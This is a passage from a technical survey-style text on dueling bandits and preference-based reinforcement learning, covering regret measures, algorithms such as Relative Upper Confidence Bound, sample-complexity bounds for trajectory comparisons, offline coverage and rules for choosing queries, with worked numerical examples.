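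Interleaving merges the two rankings into one list. Suppose one ranking begins with pages a, b and c, and the other with b, d and a. A simple version takes the best unused page from each ranking in turn, which gives a, b, c, d. A click on d counts for the second ranking, which supplied it. The user sees an ordinary list of results and doesn't know that two rankings are being compared.

In Yue and Joachims' system, a ranking function scores each page by a weighted sum of its features. The learner keeps a current set of weights and, for each new query, tries a small random change to them. If the changed version wins the duel, the learner moves the weights a little in that direction. Because the changes are small, users never see results much worse than the current ones. In tests with artificial score functions, this method behaved much like one that was given the exact probability of winning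 each duel. A more realistic test used data from a commercial search engine, with 367 features for each query-page pair, but a program still simulated the users.

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the simpler case of a fixed list of options. Their example is a company that installs a search system with several built-in ranking functions and has to find the one that suits its documents. The rest of the theory here mostly concerns this case.

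### What a duel costs

A search engine that experiments on its users pays for every poor page it shows. Cumulative regret adds up these losses. It measures the learner's choices over many rounds, unlike segment regret, which measures the decisions within a clip. If $a^*$ is the best option and the learner picks $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$, the usual definition is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\big(P(a^* \succ x_t) - ½\big) + \big(P(a^* \succ y_t) - ½\big)}{2}$$

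Suppose A beats B 65% of the time and C 85% of the time. A duel between A and B then has a regret of (0 + 0.15)/2 = 0.075, and one between B and C has a regret of (0.15 + 0.35)/2 = 0.25. Only a duel between A and itself has zero regret, so a learner with low total regret must eventually play A against itself in nearly every round. For a search engine, this would mean showing only A's results.

Dueling an option against itself gives the learner no information, because each side has an even chance of winning. The learner in a dueling bandit therefore has to include a worse option in every duel it learns from, whereas in an ordinary bandit it can play the best option and still learn more about that option's payoff.

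Yue and colleagues also define weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options. A duel between A and C then adds no regret. Weak regret suits cases where the user can easily ignore the worse option.

If every option has a score, the learner can also measure regret in units of score. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) defines regret as the best option's score minus the average score of the two options shown. The choice of measure matters most when some options are very bad. Suppose A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores −3, and the link is logistic. In score, C is six times as far below A as B is. But A beats B 73% of the time and C 99.8% of the time, so the preference-based regret for C is only about twice that for B, since it can never exceed ½ for an option. Preference-based regret still makes sense when no score exists.

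### Relative Upper Confidence Bound, step by step

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) adapts a standard method for ordinary bandits. That method adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and plays the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options tried less often, so the method plays options that either look good or have rarely been tried.

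The dueling version keeps such an estimate for every pair. If $i$ has won $w_{ij}$ of its $n_{ij}$ duels with $j$, its optimistic win rate in round $t$ is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

and $u_{ii}$ is always ½. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the optimistic win rate for every pair.
2. Pick a champion at random from the options whose optimistic win rate is at least ½ against every other option. If there are none, pick any option.
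3. Pick as challenger the option with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion. The champion itself is a possible challenger.
4. Run the duel and record the winner.

Suppose three options, A, B and C, have been compared in pairs, 20 times per pair. A has won 13 duels against B and 17 against C, and B has won 12 against C. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, the bonus in round 61 is 0.32 for every pair. The table shows each option's win rate and, after the arrow, its optimistic win rate.

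| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.65 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 1.17 |
| B | 0.35 → 0.67 | | 0.60 → 0.92 |
| C | 0.15 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.72 | |

C can't be champion, because even its optimistic win rate against A is below ½. A and B both can. The next three rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Champion | Challengers' optimistic win rates | Duel | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
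| 61 | B | A 0.97, C 0.72, B 0.50 | B against A | A |
| 62 | A | B 0.65, A 0.50, C 0.47 | A against B | B |
| 63 | A | B 0.67, A 0.50, C 0.48 | A against B | A |

The learner now duels A against B, because only B might still be better than A. The bonus grows slowly with $t$, so if C plays no more duels, its optimistic win rate against A climbs back to ½ around round 122, and the learner tests it again. If the observed win rates stay the same, the optimistic win rates of B and C against A both fall below ½ around round 155, after about 114 duels between A and B and 21 between A and C. A's strongest challenger is then A itself, so the learner duels A against A, which adds no regret.

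The bonus is designed to make it easy for an option to become champion but hard for the champion to be compared with itself. A learner that compared an option with itself too early could get stuck on a wrong option and never correct the mistake.

Zoghi and colleagues tested the method on sets of 16, 32 and 64 ranking functions, using win rates from interleaved lists with simulated clicks. After 4.5 million rounds, it had accumulated a fifth to a tenth as much regret as the best earlier method.

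### How much the learner assumes

The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) sorts algorithms mainly by their assumptions about the preferences. The table goes from strong assumptions to weak ones. In it, $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best option and option $i$, and $\Delta$ is the smallest such gap. The gap is measured in score in the first row, in win rate above ½ in the next two, and in Borda score (the average chance of beating another option) in the fourth. All rates leave out constant factors, and the last two also leave out some logarithms.

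| Assumption | Regret after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| Every option has a score, and the link is known and linear | $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ |
| The options have a consistent order, with strong stochastic transitivity | $K \log T/\Delta$ |
| A Condorcet winner exists | $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ |
| None, judged by Borda score, with a clear gap | $K \log T/\Delta^2$ |
| None, judged by Borda score, with any gap | $K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ |

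The terms $\log T/\Delta_i$ come from the number of duels needed to tell two options apart and the regret each duel adds. If A beats B 55% of the time, the gap is 0.05, and telling this from an even match takes on the order of $1/0.05^2 = 400$ duels. Multiplying this number by $\log T$ makes a lasting mistake unlikely enough that it adds little to the expected regret. Each duel adds regret of 0.025, in proportion to the gap, so one of the two factors of $1/\Delta_i$ cancels.

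A known score helps most when there are infinitely many options, such as all possible weights for a ranking function, because the learner can infer the quality of options it has never tried. In Yue and Joachims' setting, regret over $T$ searches grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, so sixteen times as many searches halve the bound on average regret per search.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires no score. It means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Yue and colleagues also assume that A's lead over C is no larger than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. Their algorithm keeps one candidate, compares it with all remaining options in turn, and drops any option that is clearly worse. An option that proves clearly better becomes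 the new candidate. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the resulting rate by more than a constant factor.

Real data often violate strong stochastic transitivity. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reproduces measured win rates for six ranking functions from the search engine of an archive of scientific papers. The best function beats the second 55% of the time, and the second beats the fourth 55% of the time, but the best beats the fourth only 54% of the time. Given the first two rates, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 60%. Some of these small differences may be noise, but Zoghi and colleagues also found cycles among their 64 ranking functions. Large subsets rarely had a consistent order, but more than 97% of subsets of any size had a Condorcet winner.

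Early attempts to weaken the assumption led to large regret bounds. One algorithm allowed violations of transitivity up to a factor $\gamma$, but its regret bound contained $\gamma^7$. In the smallest of Zoghi and colleagues' tests, $\gamma$ was 4.85, which multiplies the bound by about 63,000. Their own algorithm needs only a Condorcet winner, but its first bound adds a term for each pair of the $K$ options, so it grows with $K^2$. They later reduced this to $K \log T$.

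Komiyama and colleagues showed that assuming only a Condorcet winner need not cost anything in the long run. Any algorithm that does well on all problems of this kind must lose at least

$$\log T \times \sum_{i \neq a^*} \min_{j}\ \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2\, D(p_{ij}\,\|\,½)}$$

for large $T$, where $j$ ranges over the options that beat $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$ beats $j$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with that chance and a fair one. The same limit holds if the learner knows that the options have a consistent order, so this extra knowledge does not help. They also give an algorithm that reaches the limit.

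For the six ranking functions and a million searches, the formula gives a regret of about 290, from roughly 11,000 informative duels. Choosing both functions at random would give a regret of about 60,000.

The formula takes a minimum because the best option isn't always the best opponent for ruling out another option. Suppose A beats B, C and D 60% of the time each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B 90% of the time. Ruling out B as the best option by playing it against A takes many duels, because a 60% win rate is hard to tell from an even match. Playing B against D adds twice as much regret per duel but takes so many fewer duels that the total regret is about nine times smaller.

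### Why Borda regret grows faster

When no Condorcet winner exists, the learner needs another definition of the best option. One is the Borda winner, which always exists. To find it, the learner can play an option against random opponents and count each win as a reward of 1. The option's average reward is then its Borda score, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can find the option with the highest score. Zoghi and colleagues concluded that finding the Borda winner requires no special methods.

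This is true if only the chosen option counts towards regret. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, point out that it is false when both options count. Random opponents are, in expectation, no better than the average option, so they add the same expected regret in every round, and total regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) prove in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose half the options are good and half are bad. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option, the Borda winner, which beats them with probability $0.9 + \epsilon$. Options within each group are evenly matched, so the learner can find the Borda winner only by playing good options against bad ones. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, however small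 $\epsilon$ is.

Finding the winner therefore adds about $K/\epsilon^2$ to the regret, because the regret from each duel no longer shrinks with the gap. Settling for another good option adds about $\epsilon T$. In the hardest problem for the learner, these two amounts are equal, with $\epsilon = (K/T)^{1/3}$ and each amount $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10 options and a million rounds, $\epsilon$ is about 0.02 and the regret is about 21,500, ignoring constants. The worst-case rate for ordinary bandits, $\sqrt{KT}$, gives about 3,200.

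The problem remains even when the learner knows features of the options. Wu and colleagues assume that each pair of options has $d$ known features that determine its win rate through a link function. They prove that regret must grow as $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, even when preferences never change. Features help when there are many options, because the learner no longer has to sample each one separately.

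Zoghi and colleagues argue that a search engine should look for the Condorcet winner despite the slower rate, because users would choose it over the Borda winner in a direct comparison. This argument does not apply when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Turning duels into ordinary bandits

Ordinary bandits have a much larger literature, so a general way to convert one problem into the other would save a lot of work. Ailon and colleagues show how to do it when each option has a score between 0 and 1 and the link is linear:

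$$P(y \succ x) = \frac{1 + \mu(y) - \mu(x)}{2}$$

Suppose the left-hand option always has a score of 0.5. A right-hand option with a score of 0.8 then wins 65% of its duels, and one with a score of 0.2 wins 35%. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, choosing the right-hand option is an ordinary bandit problem, and the option with the highest score has the highest average reward.

The left-hand option has to improve as well, or it will keep adding regret. Ailon and colleagues propose three ways of doing this:

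- Doubler divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. It draws the left-hand option from the options that the right-hand side played in the previous period. Regret grows by at most an extra factor of about $\log T$, and the method also works with infinitely many options.
- MultiSBM runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left-hand option, and each round's right-hand option becomes the next round's left-hand one. It avoids the extra factor, but needs a finite list of options.
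- Sparring runs two bandit algorithms against each other. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0.

Sparring did best in all 16 of their test problems, but they could not prove a bound for it. A proof is difficult because each side's payoffs depend on what the other is currently playing. An option that wins often early on may lose later because the opponent has improved, whereas the guarantees of most bandit algorithms require each option's average payoff to stay the same.

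Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, solved this by choosing a different bandit algorithm for each side. They use one that allows payoffs to change in any way from round to round, as if an adversary chose them, but that does better when one option is consistently best. They show that the expected regret of the duels, measured against any fixed option, equals the average of the two sides' regrets, so a guarantee for each side also gives one for the duels.

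When there is a Condorcet winner, this method achieves the rate in the table without assuming that options have scores. If preferences change arbitrarily, regret grows at most as $\sqrt{KT}$, and the method doesn't need to be told in advance which case applies. This bound also covers a fixed cycle like the one among the three gaits. After enough rounds, no single option beats the learner's average mix of choices by more than a small margin, so the mix is close to the von Neumann winner. The slower $T^{2/3}$ rate therefore comes from judging options by Borda score, not simply from the lack of a Condorcet winner.

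A more obvious conversion fails because it leads the learner to play the best option against the worst. It treats each pair as a single option and rewards the learner whenever the left-hand side wins, which happens most reliably in that pair. In the earlier example, the learner would settle on A against C, which adds 0.175 to its regret in every round. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that regret under this conversion grows in proportion to $T$ unless all policies are equally good.

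### Two answers to a prompt

The best option often depends on the situation. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context before each round, such as a search query or a description of the user. The learner then picks two options for that context and sees which one wins.

Choosing between two answers to a prompt has the same structure. The prompt is the context, the possible answers are the options, and the rater's choice decides the duel. The language model is the policy that picks the options. The usual training set-up treats a whole answer as one action, so it needs no states or steps.

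*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) gives an algorithm for this problem. A prediction model, fitted to all earlier duels, estimates how strongly each option would be preferred to each other option in the current context. The algorithm collects these estimates in a table $\hat Y$, with 0 for an even match, and looks for probabilities $p$ such that every option $i$ satisfies

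$$\sum_b \hat Y_{ib}\, p_b + \frac{2}{\gamma\, p_i} \le \frac{5K}{\gamma}$$

It then draws both options independently from $p$ and adds the result to the data. The sum is option $i$'s predicted lead over a random draw from $p$, so no option may be much better than such a draw. The other term on the left prevents the algorithm from dropping an option too early. Suppose there are two options, A and B, $\gamma$ is 100, and A has a predicted lead of 0.4 over B. The probability of drawing B must then lie between about 4% and 19%. A larger $\gamma$ allows less exploration.

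For large enough $T$, regret is at most $\sqrt{5KT\,\text{Reg}(T)}$, where $\text{Reg}(T)$ measures how much worse the model's predictions are than those of the best model in its class. If prediction is easy, $\text{Reg}(T)$ grows slowly, so regret grows only a little faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

Training on fresh comparisons resembles this procedure, because developers often draw both answers from the current language model. The guarantee does not carry over directly, because a language model can write a huge number of answers to one prompt. A bound that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ is then too large to be useful, and the learner has to generalise across answers as well as prompts. Learning from a fixed set of stored comparisons is not a bandit problem, because the learner can't choose what to compare.

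Regret may also be the wrong measure when a paid rater compares the answers, because a poor answer wastes only a few seconds of the rater's time and the developer cares mainly about the final model. Regret is more relevant when a chatbot shows both answers to someone who needs help, because every poor answer then affects the user directly, as in web search.

### Changing preferences, late answers and consequences

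Preferences may also change over time, for example because people want different films in the evening than in the morning. Saha and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner can still achieve Borda regret of about $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when preferences change arbitrarily, which is little more than the worst-case regret with fixed preferences. Their algorithm draws both options from the same distribution, gives more weight to wins in pairs it rarely draws, and keeps trying every option occasionally. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends methods that handle both fixed and changing preferences to rounds with more than two options, for Condorcet and Borda winners.

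Answers may also arrive late. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier contextual algorithms assume an immediate answer, although human raters and complicated evaluations can take an unpredictable time. It develops methods that handle the delay and tests them on tasks including choosing prompts for a language model. For problems without context, running Saha and Gaillard's conversion with a bandit algorithm that handles delays gives a dueling algorithm that handles them too.

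In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) add states and time back to the problem. Their example is a website that shows a user two items and records which one the user clicks. The pair affects what the user wants next, so the learner has to consider the state each duel leads to. They assume that preferences can change arbitrarily between runs and measure regret by Borda score.

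For $T$ runs of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $K$ options, they prove that the best achievable regret over many runs is of order

$$(H^3 S K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

If the pair had no effect on the next state, each state would be a separate dueling bandit, and $H^3$ would become $H^2$. The effect of duels on later states therefore doubles the regret in a run of eight steps. In the hardest cases, the duels that reveal the best option also lead to worse states for the rest of the run. If the learner doesn't know how pairs affect the next state, learning this adds only slower-growing terms to the regret.

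At every step in this problem, the learner receives an answer comparing two options in the same state. A rater who compares two trajectories gives a single answer that covers everything that happened in both. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that neither problem reduces directly to the other.

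## How many trajectory comparisons are needed, and which

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks the two options that the rater compares. When behaviour unfolds over time, the learner can only pick two policies. Each policy runs once, and the rater compares the resulting trajectories. Suppose a robot walks ten metres under one policy but falls in one run out of five, and walks eight metres under another and never falls. The robot won't fall under the first policy in most pairs, so the learner needs many comparisons to weigh the extra distance against the risk of falling. The learner also has to find out how actions change the state, and each comparison gives it one bit of information about runs that may contain hundreds of decisions.

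### Choosing two policies to compare

Pacchiano and colleagues give a method for this problem. As before, a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Assume first that the learner knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. It can then calculate any policy's average features without running it, and only the weights are unknown. Each round has five steps:

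1. Estimate the weights by logistic regression, which predicts each past answer from the difference between the two trajectories' features.
2. Form a confidence set, which contains all weights close enough to the estimate to be plausible.
3. Drop every policy that some other policy beats under all plausible weights.
4. Among the remaining policies, pick the two whose difference in score is most uncertain.
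5. Run both policies once and ask the rater which trajectory is better.

If $x$ is the difference between two policies' average features, the uncertainty about their difference in score is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}$. The matrix $V$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over past comparisons, plus a small regularisation term, where $z$ is the difference between the two compared trajectories' features. Suppose the features are speed and steadiness, and the trajectories differed only by one unit of speed in 100 past comparisons and only by one unit of steadiness in 4 others. Without regularisation, the square root is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ for policies that differ by one unit of speed and $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for policies that differ by one unit of steadiness.

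Now suppose the estimated weights are 1 for speed and 0.8 for steadiness, and the learner allows a margin of three times the uncertainty. A policy that is one unit slower than an otherwise equal one trails by 1, which exceeds the margin of 0.3, so the learner drops it. A policy that is one unit less steady trails by 0.8, which is within the margin of 1.5, so the learner keeps it and compares it with the steadier one. The learner only compares policies that could still be the best, so the losses shrink as the confidence set does.

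Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret in units of score, as in some dueling bandits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with high probability the total after $T$ rounds is at most about

$$(\kappa + BW)\, d\,\sqrt{T}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of a trajectory's list of features and $W$ the largest possible size of the list of weights. Average regret per round falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Having twice as many features also quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same average regret.

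The constant $\kappa$ is the largest value that $1/(P(1-P))$ can take, where $P$ is the probability that the better trajectory wins:

| Largest possible difference in score | Probability that the better trajectory wins | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

A lopsided comparison reveals little about the weights, because many different weights predict the same answer with near certainty. If most comparisons are lopsided, the learner needs many more of them. In the bound, $\kappa$ is set by the most lopsided comparison that could occur, even if it never does. When rewards add up over a trajectory, the largest possible difference in total reward grows with the trajectory's length, and $\kappa$ grows exponentially with that length.

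If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it counts how often it has tried each action in each state and widens its margins where the counts are low. It also favors pairs of policies that visit unfamiliar states. For runs of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, this adds about $H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}$ to the regret, which still grows as $\sqrt{T}$ but now also depends on $S$ and $A$.

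### Turning comparisons into rewards

Comparisons seem to contain less information than rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, ask whether this makes learning harder. Their method runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies the rewards it needs. It first records one trajectory from a random policy as a fixed reference, and keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the method does the following:

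1. It calculates how far the trajectory's reward lies above or below the reference under each function in the set.
2. If the functions nearly agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it asks for many comparisons between the trajectory and the reference, and inverts the link function to turn the share of wins into a difference in reward.
4. It removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

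Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more runs than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where $g$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function, equal to $1/\kappa$ for the logistic curve. The eluder dimension $d_R$ is roughly the number of times that a new trajectory's reward can surprise a learner whose estimate fits all the earlier ones. For a weighted sum of $d$ features, it is about $d$. The length of training doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that needs ten million runs may need no more answers than one that needs ten thousand.

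Two simpler methods lack this advantage. Asking raters about every run makes their work grow as training continues. Learning the whole reward function before training begins requires a varied collection of trajectories, which can be as hard to gather as the original task is to solve.

On this analysis, comparisons are not much harder to learn from than rewards, as long as the link function is known and its slope is not too small. Wang and colleagues show that without these conditions, even unlimited comparisons may not determine the best policy. The slope condition is hard to meet for whole trajectories, because $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially with their length. The method also needs independent answers to the same question, and a person who sees a pair again will probably remember the previous answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an extension in which raters rank several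 trajectories at once. This reduces the number of questions in theory, but a person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same trajectory independently.

Learning from comparisons is also possible when no score explains the preferences. If the preference depends only on the final states, two learning algorithms can play against each other, as in the bandit method Sparring. When the number of states is small, the algorithms need about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the von Neumann winner.

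### An answer at every step

A website that shows two items at each step collects many comparisons per run. In the setting of Tsuchiya and colleagues, the learner estimates all $K$ items' Borda scores in a state from one comparison of a randomly drawn pair. The left-hand item's estimate is $-K$ if it loses and 0 if it wins, and all other items' estimates are 0. On average, an item's estimate equals minus its probability of losing to a random opponent.

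The algorithm needs these random comparisons in every state, including rarely visited ones, so it considers only policies that make them with a fixed probability everywhere. It also has to choose the two items in each comparison jointly. For example, a policy that pairs item 1 with itself half the time and item 2 with itself the other half never shows the two items together. Drawing each item separately would show them together half the time and could lead users to different states. A second algorithm runs faster, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}K^{2/3}$.

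### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Often the comparisons already exist and the learner can't ask for more. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case. Suppose the dataset contains trajectories X and Y but nothing like trajectory Z, and three reward functions fit the answers about equally well:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
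| First reward function | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second reward function | 0 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Third reward function (the first minus 5) | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| Lowest score | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| Lowest score relative to X | 0 | 1 | −2 |

A learner that uses the first function chooses Z, although it has no evidence about Z. A pessimistic learner, which judges each option by its lowest plausible score, also favours Z here. The comparisons determine only differences in score between trajectories, so the third function still fits if all its scores are lowered by 5. Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference, such as the average trajectory in the dataset, before taking the minimum. With X as the reference, the learner chooses Y.

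For the same reason, the data must cover differences in reward. Zhan and colleagues compare a candidate reward function's error on the difference between a good policy and the reference with its typical error on pairs in the dataset. If the ratio of the first error to the second is small for every candidate, the comparisons support learning that policy, even if they cover other policies badly. This ratio never exceeds the trajectory coverage, the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the good policy to its probability in the data.

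Trajectory coverage can be extremely poor. Suppose each trajectory has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the recorded policy chose at random. Only about one in a million recorded trajectories would then be the best one, although each of its actions would appear in half of them. When rewards are recorded for every step, covering the individual actions is enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons can require more coverage than this, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning from stored comparisons is strictly harder than learning from per-step rewards.

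Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find conditions under which covering the actions is enough after all. They assume that a trajectory's worth is the sum of its step rewards, that both trajectories in a pair are sampled independently from the same recorded policy, and that this policy's actions depend only on the current state. They also assume the learner's models can represent the true rewards and values. In the example, the learner can then work out what each of the 20 choices contributes without seeing the best run.

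If each run has a numerical label for its return instead of a comparison, getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy takes about $H^4C/\epsilon^2$ runs, where $C$ measures coverage of single actions and is 2 in the example. Ren and Xie prove that no method can improve on the factor $H^4$, whereas the known lower limit with a reward at every step is $H^3$. For runs of $H = 100$ steps, the difference is a factor of 100. It arises even in a task with one state per step and no randomness, so it comes from having only one label for the whole run. Comparisons need the same number of runs, apart from constants that depend on the link function over the range of possible returns.

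This result depends on additivity. Suppose a run scores 1 if all its steps succeed and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps, nearly every recorded run scores 0, and the learner can't tell from it which choices were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need more than 260,000 runs to get within 1/8 of the best policy, and that this number doubles with each extra step. Some other non-additive scores can still be learned if they preserve enough information about the individual steps.

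Zhan and colleagues show that if raters compare single actions by their advantage, the number of comparisons needed depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest return, and the largest return can be much bigger. The result assumes coverage of pairs of actions and a limit on how often the best action is nearly tied with another.

### When the learner cannot see the whole state

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies reward learning when some of the state is hidden, as when a chatbot can read what a user writes but not what the user wants or believes. The learner assigns probabilities to the hidden states and updates them after each observation, using a learned model of the environment. It averages each step's features over these probabilities and then fits the comparisons by logistic regression.

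The error in the learned weights has three parts. One comes from the limited number of comparisons $N$, another from wrong probabilities for the hidden states, and the last from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. With the recommended regularisation, the bound is roughly

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + c\,\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$$

where $\epsilon_b$ is the average error in the probabilities and $c$ depends on the problem. More comparisons reduce only the first term. If $\epsilon_b$ is 0.04, cutting it to 0.01 halves the second term, which no number of answers can do. A developer may therefore gain more from recording extra runs without labels, because they improve the model of the environment. The result assumes that errors in the probabilities fade over time, which Zolnouri and Cayci say can fail when the environment is nearly deterministic.

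### Rules for choosing questions

When the learner can choose which trajectories to compare, it usually picks pairs for which it can't predict the answer. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the usual rules: pick the comparison with the least confident prediction, the highest entropy, the smallest gap in probability between the top two answers, or the largest expected change to the model. With only two possible answers, the first three rules all pick the pair whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%.

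Such a pair may be a waste of time, because two equally good clips also give 50%. An ensemble can separate real ties from ignorance. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

| Predictions of three models | Entropy of the average, in bits | Standard deviation | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
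| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the first two pairs equally. Information gain favours the second pair, as does disagreement, the rule from the 2017 system.

Another rule, D-optimal design, maximises the determinant of the matrix $V$. In the example with speed and steadiness, the determinant is 100 × 4 = 400. One more comparison of speed raises it to 404, and one more of steadiness raises it to 500. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this rule because people can't answer a question after every run. Its algorithm collects many pairs of trajectories, then picks the most informative ones and sends them to raters together.

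These rules choose among trajectories that already exist. Nabail and colleagues also plan which trajectories to create, adding a bonus to the predicted reward wherever their models of reward, dynamics or value are uncertain. They then search all recorded behaviour for pairs whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. A program made all the comparisons in their experiments. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, success averaged over training was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% to 62.6% for three other methods. It fell to 69.3% without the rule for choosing pairs and to 75.5% without the reward bonus in planning, so choosing the pairs mattered more than that bonus. Their rule also beat the disagreement and entropy rules on difficult tasks, and on one door-opening task the entropy rule achieved only 0.1% success.

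A learned model of the environment can also supply the clips. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* generates varied questions from such a model, so the robot doesn't have to perform risky behaviour just to show it to a rater.

### When random questions do as well

Other experiments found smaller gains. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from raters with conflicting goals, chose the segment pairs with the highest entropy from a pool ten times as large as needed. This did only modestly better than choosing at random, and the amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered more. The 2017 experiments with random pairs and single frames are consistent with this.

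For language models, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively selecting pairs. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation on fresh answers, using automated judges in place of people. The active rule did not reliably raise win rates above those from random pairs, and each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. They argue that a trained language model's own answers are already informative, so the model learns enough from random pairs.

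The active rule did help one fragile model, which had 2 billion parameters. When this model learned from random pairs to avoid harmful answers, some runs collapsed, and with one judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points. With the active rule, accuracy did not fall. This benefit mostly disappeared with stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one unusual selection rule. It picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differ most. The model already predicts a clear winner in these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting by disagreement or information gain would fail. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports gains for its own rule on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The trained reward models picked the best of eight new answers, and two other reward models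 evaluated the choices. The gain was largest over a baseline called selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design.

Most of these studies report better performance with the same number of labels, and few measure how many labels a selection rule saves. Even then, the saving may matter little if labels are easy to collect and selecting the questions takes a lot of computing. It matters more when an expert has to watch a long run on a physical robot to give each label.

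### Bounds and practice

The theoretical bounds require far more comparisons than people use in practice. Suppose a toy problem has ten states, two actions, ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and we allow an error of 1 in a return of at most 10. If raters compare single steps, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives about a million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If they compare whole trajectories, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ alone can be 19 million times larger than for single steps. Yet Christiano and colleagues used neural networks to train simulated robots with 700 human comparisons per task, on tasks with far more complicated states.

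Part of the gap arises because the bounds cover the hardest problem of each kind, and walking-robot tasks are not designed to be as hard as possible. The clips are also short, so in most comparisons neither clip is far better than the other. The bounds guarantee a nearly optimal policy, whereas the experiments usually compare one trained agent with another.

It is also unclear what to use for $d$, the number of features, when the reward model is a neural network. If $d$ were the number of weights, 700 comparisons could not give a useful guarantee for a network with 10,000 weights. Such networks still learn from that many comparisons, so the number of weights must greatly overstate how much the comparisons have to determine. Nobody knows in advance what number to use instead, so the formulas are more useful for predicting how the required number of comparisons grows than for deciding how many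 to collect.

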